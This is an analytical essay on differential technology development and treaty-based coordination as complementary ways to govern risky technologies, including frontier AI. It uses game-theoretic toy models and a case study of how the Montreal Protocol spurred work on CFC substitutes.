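# Differential technology development as a complement to coordination-based AI governance

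## What differential technology development and coordination mean

Differential technology development and coordination are two approaches to the risks of new technology. The first means trying to have protection ready before a danger arrives, and the second means trying to get rival states or companies to accept a common limit on the danger itself. Both approaches are older than the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), and the clearest examples come from other fields.

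Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of encryption. A fully developed quantum computer, a machine that computes with the quantum states of matter, could break nearly all current encryption systems. Cryptographers can foresee this, so they are designing "quantum-safe" encryption, which doesn't require anyone to agree to stop building quantum computers. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to get it into use before quantum computers become powerful enough to break current systems.

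Governments relied on agreement to restrict blinding lasers. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol to the United Nations convention on conventional weapons, banning the use of laser weapons designed to blind people. It took effect in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it as the first time since the prohibition of exploding bullets in 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Interest in such weapons appears low, according to Sandberg, although developers have since produced weapons that dazzle, which may partly get round the protocol.

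Differential technology development means delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it, so that the protective ones arrive first. Coordination means two or more parties accepting limits or duties that each would avoid if acting alone. The two overlap because differential technology development includes delay, and when several parties could build a technology, a lasting delay usually requires some agreement among them.

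### Origins of the idea

According to Sandberg, the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, may be the earliest example of differential technology development. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they also developed and taught defensive warfare techniques, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, because no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanoscale machines, a prominent worry at the time, could be fatal to humanity. Bostrom thought people could still influence the speed of development and perhaps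 its sequence, so he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom proposed this alongside coordination. In the same paper he called for a framework for international action, arguing that national laws against a destructive technology bring little safety if less scrupulous countries develop it anyway. He also listed surveillance and information technology among the technologies worth promoting, partly because they make regulation easier to enforce.

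Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. A ban, like a lock on a house, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. Nielsen suggests that even without a formal ban, public opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of nuclear technology so costly to develop that nobody pursued them. He would count bans among the tools of differential technology development.

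Bostrom returned to both subjects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI that far exceeds human abilities. The chapter "The strategic picture" discusses differential technological development and, later, collaboration between AI projects. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of those later pages, Bostrom expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety and a fairer distribution of the gains.

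*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, gave the idea a fuller academic treatment. Its claims for the approach became more modest over time. The original abstract proposed it as a "principle" of responsible innovation. The version last revised in December 2023 describes it as "one lens" for generating governance options and states that it does not replace broader governance of innovation. The abstract does not discuss treaties specifically, so it is not a verdict on international agreements. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), uses a new name for much the same idea.

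According to a passage from the 2022 paper reproduced in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, delaying a technology may be difficult unless a single actor or a few coordinating actors lead progress on it. The passage also suggests that international organisations may have the most leverage for technologies that affect global power.

### Four categories of technology

*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a post by the same five authors announcing the 2022 paper, sorts the relevant technologies into four categories.

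- **Risk-increasing technologies** cause harm insidiously or could cause a catastrophe. Coal-fired power does gradual damage. Laboratory methods that make a pathogen more transmissible could lead to a sudden disaster.
- **Safety technologies** reduce harm by modifying the risky technology, as carbon capture does when an operator fits it to a power station.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm and leave the risky technology as it was. A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens would protect people whatever a laboratory had done to one member of the class.
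- **Substitute technologies** give similar benefits at lower risk. Solar power can replace coal. Sandberg adds a case from wildlife disease, where vaccines that use no virus as a carrier could replace vaccines that spread by themselves from animal to animal.

Sandberg calls the safety, defensive and substitute categories "safemaking" technologies. "Protective technology" is a plainer collective name.

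The borders between these categories are not sharp. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags under defensive technology, but they could equally be called safety technology, because a manufacturer has to build them into the car. The classification of verification tools matters more here. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement, by means the other parties can trust. Sandberg counts tools for monitoring compliance as safety technology, alongside the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Monitoring tools fit that category only loosely because, unlike a lock, they don't change the weapon. A satellite that photographs missile silos lowers the risk only if governments have promised something that the photographs can confirm, or if they would act on what they see.

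It can also be hard to decide which technologies increase risk. Nielsen collects cases where well-informed people give opposite answers and each side finds its own obvious. Some regard geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a defence against global warming, but Bostrom has warned against developing any form of it that would let one individual change the climate drastically. Bostrom listed surveillance as risk-reducing in 2002, but Nielsen expects it to raise risk by default. The same 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early to help against nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify superintelligence as risk-reducing. He advises having independent evaluators with different backgrounds reassess such judgements regularly. That seems right, especially for an agreement that would write the categories into its text.

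### Why the order of arrival matters

Much of this thinking draws on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg takes seriously the version that an advanced civilisation will be able to acquire any significant capability that somebody in it wants. He does not take the conjecture literally, since resources are finite and there are fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

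The historical record gives the conjecture some support. None of the attempts to ban or control technologies in Sandberg's survey was completely effective. They worked best where a technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where one authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail where small groups could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as happened with American export controls on encryption in the 1990s.

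If the conjecture is roughly true, a ban mostly delays a technology. The delay is still valuable, because the harm depends on how long the danger exists without the protection. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected world runs a 2 per cent risk of disaster each year and that protection removes the risk completely. If protection arrives twenty years after the danger, the chance of a disaster in the interval is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If it arrives five years after, the chance is about 10 per cent, and if it arrives before the danger, there is no unprotected interval. The world ends up with the same inventions in all three cases. Bringing protection forward reduces the risk as much as holding the danger back by the same number of years, provided that work on protection continues during the delay.

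Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and he argues that if they had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. The order in which technologies arrive can also have lasting effects because an early technology attracts investment, sets standards that later ones must meet, and shapes the regulations under which they compete.

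This helps only if people can change the order in which technologies arrive and can tell which order is better. Sandberg's most encouraging example of changing the order is solar power, where the price of a module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. Five doublings at that rate cut the price to about a third, so buyers who pay for early deployment also make later deployment cheaper.

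Foresight is less dependable. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used a translation when designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects.

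### Forms of coordination and the collective-action problem

Coordination can take several forms besides treaties, which bind states under international law. Companies can make agreements among themselves, as DNA-synthesis firms have done by adopting a common protocol for screening customers' orders. Standards can specify how people must build or equip something. Narita and Wagner cite the equipment rules for oil tankers under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. Governments can also pass similar domestic laws in parallel, as most countries did to prohibit human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg attributes the apparent success of those bans to very low demand.

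Where demand is high, the parties face a collective-action problem. Each prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each gains by racing while the other holds back. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Racing is still the better choice for each if they only promise to hold back, because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs.

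Some standards have a more favourable structure because equipment may be worth more to each user when others adopt it too, which economists call a network externality. Adopting alone might then yield 2 instead of 4, so a party that expected the other to hold back would also hold back. The difficulty becomes what each party expects the other to do. Narita and Wagner point out that adoption takes time, and that uncertainty about what others will do later can prevent the parties from reaching the good outcome.

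For AI, Bostrom described a race in which each team's performance depends on its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions, so competition leads teams to take fewer precautions. In the reading group post *Superintelligence 28*, however, the organiser observes that the winner has to live in the world its precautions protected, so teams would often choose too little safety rather than none. Miles Brundage, quoted in the same post, doubts that safety and capability always trade off, since customers may reward careful firms. Rivalry also does not always lead to a race. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

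Restraint can fail even among parties who all mean well. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a technology that would be a mistake to release, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging whether to release it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg notes that unilateral action can help with protective technology, because one funder who sees the value of a project can be enough to start it.

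A slowdown by the cautious alone may be harmful. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik argues that if everyone except the people pursuing fast breakthroughs stops to reflect, those who stop will have less influence on the result. He favours a broader programme in which philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation advance ahead of technical power.

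Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, proposes that uncertainty and unevenly distributed capacities create a severe collective-action problem for novel technologies, which eases over time. If he is right, states find it hardest to coordinate in the period when changing the order in which technologies arrive would do the most good.

### Some terms from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Alignment is the work of making AI systems intrinsically motivated to behave safely. Sandberg treats powerful AI as a risk-increasing technology and wants alignment to be developed before it.

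Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system, counted in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common approximation of the compute needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Computation on that scale needs specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. Visible infrastructure of this sort has made other technologies easier to control.

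An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and an agreement that depends on a few companies controlling access does little to restrict their use. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better ones. It could speed up work on both dangerous abilities and protection, though not necessarily equally.

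## Why each approach needs the other

### When restrictions work

How well a restriction works depends largely on the technology it covers. Past bans suggest that control is easiest where a technology needs visible infrastructure, few people want it or one authority decides. Sandberg adds that bans can also work when the technology's use is obvious, but tend to fail when people have strong incentives to get it or when many different parties regulate, develop or buy it.

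Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but the infrastructure they require makes them easier to control. Nobody could keep the general principles secret, yet a bomb takes so much practical engineering that governments could restrict access to materials, processes and key components. Recreational drugs are cheap to make, easy to hide and in high demand, and their production and use remain widespread after decades of global enforcement. Online gambling falls somewhere in between. An American law of 2006 stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Gamblers could get around it, but most of the money passed through these companies, and according to Sandberg the law prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans.

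It is hard to tell how much some of the bans achieved. A 1977 convention prohibits the hostile use of weather modification, and no military has a useful version of the technology today. But the earlier cloud seeding during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and states can easily give up something that doesn't work. The cases are also examples rather than a systematic sample, so the conditions are better read as rules of thumb than as measured effects.

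A ban can also affect the wrong people. Researchers and businesses respond strongly to bans, because researchers usually work in the open and depend on funding, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty. Criminals respond less because they are already breaking the law. Sandberg suggests that the main effect of drug prohibition was to drastically reduce scientific research on the drugs, while smugglers and illicit chemists continued to innovate. A poorly targeted restriction on another risky technology could hold back the people who would have studied its dangers.

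Even the more successful bans have been violated. Chemical weapons have a treaty and a fairly effective enforcement organisation, but some states have still acquired and used them. The world can survive violations on that scale. If a single violation could be catastrophic, an imperfect ban can only delay the danger, and some kind of protection has to be ready by the time someone breaks it.

### What protective technology cannot do alone

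Changing the order in which technologies arrive helps only if protection is possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom recommends differential technology development but adds that it "does not on its own offer a solution" to some lasting dangers. These are cases where protection is much harder to develop than the destructive technology, or where attackers keep the advantage even after both technologies have matured. He thinks nuclear weapons may be one such case.

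Protection also does little to settle zero-sum contests. Sandberg expects differential technology development to fail in them, even when the parties only believe the contest is zero-sum. The Cold War provides an example, which Bostrom discusses for a different purpose. A state could put its missiles in hardened silos so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. But if it built a great many silos, its arsenal might be large enough to destroy the rival's missiles in a first strike, so the rival would have reason to fear what the state regarded as protection. Building more silos would increase that fear, which an agreed cap on numbers would address.

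People may not use a protective technology even when it threatens nobody. An operator who fits carbon capture to a power station pays the whole cost but receives a tiny share of the benefit. Competition, shared visions and a sense that the work is important can motivate people, but Sandberg concludes from the history of green technology that these are rarely enough on their own. A rule that binds all operators removes the disadvantage of going first.

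He expects steering to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the danger, spreads easily and responds to research funding. Steering is less promising for general-purpose technologies, whose many indirect effects are hard to judge in advance. This is a problem for AI, where the same advance may help both attackers and defenders.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom hypothesises that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless governance changes a great deal. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and they have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. A few people would also destroy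 civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but his four types of vulnerability are useful even to someone who doubts it, because they call for different remedies.

A Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", is a technology that makes mass destruction so easy that a few ill-intentioned people could cause it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Penalties would not be enough, because some people would go ahead even if they knew they would be caught. Defensive technology can help against some threats, as better monitoring of disease outbreaks would help against engineered pathogens. Where no defence exists, governments would have to intercept every attempt, and Bostrom thinks this may require constant surveillance of everybody. All states would have to take part if a single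 release in one country could start a pandemic that killed billions. Better defences would reduce the amount of surveillance that states had to agree to, which matters because, as Bostrom acknowledges, such surveillance could also protect despots from rebellion.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous damage. Technology alone can sometimes change that incentive. Many nuclear strategists believe that relations between the superpowers became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each had weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Missile submarines helped most because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Neither side could have protected its ability to retaliate, and both would have had reason to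 strike first in a crisis. States in that situation would have to coordinate, although technology could still help them check that their rivals had disarmed.

"Worse global warming", or Type-2b, involves many people each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom describes an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to resist savings of up to 2 per cent, this would avert disaster only where the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent. A harmless substitute is more promising because it reduces the temptation. If the harmful action saves 5 per cent of income and the substitute saves 4.5 per cent, choosing the harmful action saves only an extra 0.5 per cent. Coordination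 is still useful for countering the remaining temptation, since some states would leave the costly work to others. It can be imperfect, because dangerous emissions take time to accumulate and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

Type-0, or "surprising strangelets", covers technologies with a hidden risk. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A similar mistake about a more dangerous experiment could destroy everything. Neither approach helps directly. By Bostrom's definition, even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, believing the benefits outweighed the harms, and nobody can design a defence against a danger they don't know about. Research into risks might reveal the danger, but that would protect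 the world only if everyone then held back.

Timing is another reason to combine the approaches. Bostrom warns that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an international agreement for decades, and that one country may change its mind by the time another is ready to join. A newly discovered danger may leave far less time. Existing protective technology can reduce the danger for part of the time governments spend negotiating.

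### Speeding up and slowing down

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that one party can often speed up a technology alone, but slowing one down usually requires many parties to agree. If some investors or developers stay out, others may take their place, particularly where the financial rewards are large, and only one of them needs to make the breakthrough. Someone who wants to advance a useful application can simply start work on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider acceleration more cooperative, because nearly everyone will accept faster progress on something beneficial, while attempts to slow other people's work are somewhat adversarial.

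American stem-cell research fits the argument. In 1996 the United States banned federal research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg recounts that private funding continued, individual states offered money to keep researchers from moving abroad, and the field carried on. The 2006 gambling law is an exception, because one government could slow a market alone by controlling payments. The asymmetry is weaker where one party controls something everyone else needs.

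Differential technology development is also weaker because the market can cancel out efforts to speed a technology up as well as efforts to slow one down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that work on an application may only replace work that companies would have funded anyway, and that cheaper automation may later make the same work trivial to repeat. They still think even a short-lived lead can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. They advise looking for applications that the market neglects, or work that will be slow to automate, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes.

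The drawback of this freedom to act is the unilateralist's curse, in which one person who overestimates the benefits can impose a mistake on everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the historical record doesn't support the principle and reports that its proposers concede this. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people wrongly think the curse affects every kind of agent. An agent who knows about it can be more cautious, much as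 an experienced bidder offers less than their own estimate of an item's value. People can therefore correct for the curse, but only if they know that others face the same choice.

Dual-use technology, which has both protective and harmful uses, is a harder test for the argument for speeding up development. In an invented example, half of all proposed projects are beneficial on balance and half are harmful, perhaps because work meant to be protective also advances dangerous abilities. Each funder judges independently, with a 20 per cent chance of approving a beneficial project and a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly approving a harmful one. The example shows how letting funders act alone affects both kinds of project.

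| | One funder | Twenty funders, any one can start a project | Twenty funders, at least two must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beneficial projects that start** | 20% | 99% | 93% |
| **Harmful projects that start** | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| **Harmful share of all projects that start** | 20% | 39% | 22% |

With twenty funders, the chance that at least one approves a beneficial project is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, so nearly all good projects go ahead. But the harmful share has almost doubled. Requiring a second approval blocks most of the harmful projects and few of the good ones. Real funders read the same research and make similar mistakes, so a second opinion would help less than the table suggests. Still, a little coordination can make steering considerably more accurate.

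The claim that speeding up is easier therefore holds for dual-use technology, but this ease is part of the danger. Nor is speeding up more cooperative, since people who expect to be harmed by the technology have good reason to object. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise part of this problem. They regard tools for automated negotiation as peripheral to general AI progress, so faster work on them should have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. Automating research in one field is more likely to help automate it in others, so they say one should weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against the benefit of more time before powerful AI. They acknowledge that people disagree about how much the extra time is worth.

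### When parties sign an agreement and keep it

Slowing a technology by agreement means changing what each party gains by breaking the agreement. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine these incentives for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Supporters of a race see a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff for a mutual race to 1, to account for the catastrophic risks of a race and doubts that the winner could dominate the loser.

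They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly correct, but their revised numbers give only weak support for restraint. A state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it still does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. The case for restraint depends on their further arguments that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that states can use agreements or deterrence to change the payoffs.

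A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how technology and agreements could change them. Suppose a party gains *g* by breaching an agreement, and a permitted substitute supplies a share *s* of that gain. The party then has only *g*(1 − *s*) left to gain from a breach. If the others detect a breach with probability *p* and impose a penalty *L*, the expected penalty is *pL*. The party complies if

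*g*(1 − *s*) < *pL*.

Let *g* be 10 and *L* be 20.

| Share supplied by a substitute (*s*) | Chance of detection (*p*) | Gain left from a breach | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | Breach |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 8 | 6 | Breach |
| 0 | 0.45 | 10 | 9 | Breach |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 8 | 9 | Compliance |

At the start, a breach is worth 4 more than the expected penalty. The substitute reduces that difference by 2 and better detection reduces it by 3, so only the two together are enough to deter a breach. Neither makes the other more effective, so they are complements only in the sense that each may be insufficient alone. A substitute that supplied more than 40 per cent of the gain would be enough on its own, as would a chance of detection above 50 per cent.

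Detection and penalties depend on each other more closely, because the expected penalty in the model is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. With a penalty of 20, raising the chance of detection by 10 percentage points adds 2 to the expected penalty, but with no penalty it adds nothing. Monitoring technology can supply the detection, but the parties have to agree on what counts as a breach and how they will respond.

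A party also has to decide whether to sign in the first place. Let *r* be the chance that the rival tries to cheat, *H* the harm from an undetected breach, *d* the share of that harm that defensive technology removes, and *B* the benefit of mutual restraint. The party signs if

*r*(1 − *p*)*H*(1 − *d*) < *B*.

With detection at the improved level of 0.45, *r* at 0.5, *H* at 40 and *B* at 8, the expected harm without defence is 0.5 × 0.55 × 40 = 11. This exceeds the benefit of 8, so the party refuses to sign. If defence halves the harm, the expected harm falls to 5.5 and the party signs.

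Defence alone could produce an agreement that nobody keeps, because in this model it makes trusting a rival safer without making the rival less likely to cheat. If detection returns to 0.3 and defence stays the same, the expected harm is 7, so the party would still sign. But the expected penalty for a breach would be only 6, so both parties would gain by cheating even if the substitute were available.

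Detection and defence can partly replace each other in a party's decision whether to sign, because better detection leaves less undetected harm for defence to remove. A detection probability of 0.65 would satisfy both conditions without a substitute or any defence, since the expected penalty of 13 would exceed the gain of 10 and the expected harm of 7 would be below the benefit of 8. The case for combining measures is therefore strongest when no single measure can improve that much.

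The model treats *r* and *B* as fixed, but they may not be. If a substitute and better detection make the rival less likely to cheat, so that *r* falls to 0.3, the expected harm is 6.6 and the party signs without any defence. Defence could also lower *B*, since a well-protected party has less need of its rival's restraint. The model also does not fit the people behind Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, because some of them would ignore any penalty.

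### Steering, restricting or doing both

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that channelling the development of AI "may be more feasible" than restricting its capabilities. They doubt that states could verify an agreement against superintelligence or would accept the monitoring it required. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. They cite several proposals for developing forms of AI that favour defenders, including the one by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt.

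This suggestion is cautious. Rendall and colleagues add that more research is needed on whether and how anyone can shift the balance between attack and defence, so it is also uncertain whether steering is feasible. The spread of hardware makes both approaches harder. If many groups could build superintelligence, inspectors would struggle to find them all, and defences would have to withstand whatever any of them built.

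Few of these writers reject restriction altogether. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think slowing dangerous AI developments should be part of the portfolio, but they consider it less promising and less neglected than accelerating protective applications. Sandberg prefers funding desirable technology to restricting dangerous technology, partly for the political reason that researchers resist threats to their funding, while new money generates excitement.

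Others want restrictions first. Rendall and colleagues cite Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates* and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* among the calls for international restrictions or a moratorium. They also argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, which is a reason to put restrictions first. If they are right, protective work may never catch up unless somebody slows frontier AI development.

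A serious objection to restricting first is that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to align them, both as objects of study and as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument on behalf of those who favour racing. If it is right, a halt would delay the protection along with the danger. The length of the delay to protection would depend on how far results from today's systems apply to more powerful ones. Researchers could also continue to study existing systems during a halt, unless the restriction also covered safety research.

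States could also restrict AI development without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects, with physical attack as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow frontier AI for a while, but warn that it could also lead to military escalation. The slowdown would not last, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving until developers no longer needed large data centres to pass the current frontier. The same improvements would weaken a treaty that relied on monitoring such centres.

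Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour using both approaches. They consider international cooperation essential and propose enforceable rules for safe development, including a collective decision not to build AGI if the risks are too high. States would also jointly develop safety techniques, ways to prevent misuse, and verification methods. They do not estimate how likely such cooperation is. Their evidence that rivals can cooperate comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers had already seen what nuclear weapons could do, but governments today have no comparable experience of superintelligence.

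The two philosophers also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and the papers differ mainly in emphasis. Rendall and colleagues still want the United States and China to cooperate, and they think joint safety research might succeed even if agreements on limits fail. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. On this view, alignment research largely avoids the zero-sum problem, at least for methods that prevent a loss of control. States have less reason to share methods that would also make a rival's AI more capable.

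## Substitutes and equipment standards in environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known case of a treaty and substitute technologies succeeding together. People disagree about whether the substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. The rules on oil tankers raise the question of whether a treaty should limit the harm itself or require equipment that prevents it. In climate policy, solar power has been a very successful substitute, but the agreements have been much weaker.

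### How the ozone agreements developed

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a substitute for refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, so industry also adopted them for air conditioning, foams, aerosol sprays and cleaning microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. A thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

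Some governments acted alone where switching away from CFCs was inexpensive. The United States banned CFC aerosols by 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries did the same. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were already available. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, recounts that some manufacturers began research on chemical substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that regulation would create a market for them.

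In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Negotiators in Montreal reached agreement before scientists firmly attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988.

The large American producers had changed their position by then. In September 1986 DuPont and the industry's main lobby group said they would accept international limits on the growth of CFC production. An international rule would bind their foreign competitors, which an American one would not. The American producers could also afford some restriction. DuPont made about half the CFCs sold in the United States, but these brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986. Industry still lobbied against a complete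 ban, and the negotiators failed to agree on one.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required high-income countries to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the outcome was in doubt until the end. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of controls in his own administration. Britain, the main European opponent, no longer held the presidency of the European Community, so countries that favoured controls led the European side.

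Trade restrictions discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Parties agreed to restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries that did not join, and they threatened to ban imports of products made with those substances. A country could not easily attract CFC factories by refusing to sign, because factories there would lose access to many customers. The restrictions became more effective as membership grew, since each new party reduced the market open to nonmembers.

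For poorer countries, the main obstacle was the cost of converting factories. In 1990 the parties met in London, agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $10 million and later saves $2 million, the extra cost is $8 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had objected to bearing the cost themselves, so the fund probably mattered, although the trade restrictions gave them another reason to join.

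A meeting in Copenhagen in 1992 tightened the controls again. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the protocol.

### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

Many accounts hold that substitutes were ready before the negotiations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Dugoua quotes, wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. This fits a theory by the economist Scott Barrett, in which states form large, self-enforcing environmental agreements only when reducing pollution is cheap. They would have made much of the reduction anyway, so the treaty adds little. Benedick, by contrast, believed the protocol moved industry in directions that had recently seemed impossible.

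Part of the disagreement is about what "available" means. Chemists knew that a good substitute had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine, which pointed to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Inventors had patented some of these in the 1930s, and two were in commercial production by 1987. But for most of them, firms still had to test toxicity, find affordable ways to make them in bulk, and redesign equipment. Recycling and more careful use could cut emissions cheaply at first, but eliminating CFCs from refrigerators and air conditioners required much more work.

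Dugoua tested the competing accounts by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, few of them from before 1987. The number of patents per year had not been trending upward before then, but patents and articles both rose steeply afterwards.

This increase could have reflected a general expansion in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She chose pollutants whose patent and article counts had followed a similar trend before 1987, then measured how much more the counts for the substitutes rose afterward. She also adjusted for the subjects the patents and articles discussed.

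The estimated effect was about 21 additional patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Each substitute also had about 13 more articles a year, compared with an earlier average of 2.2. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, a plausible delay if firms and scientists started new work after the signing.

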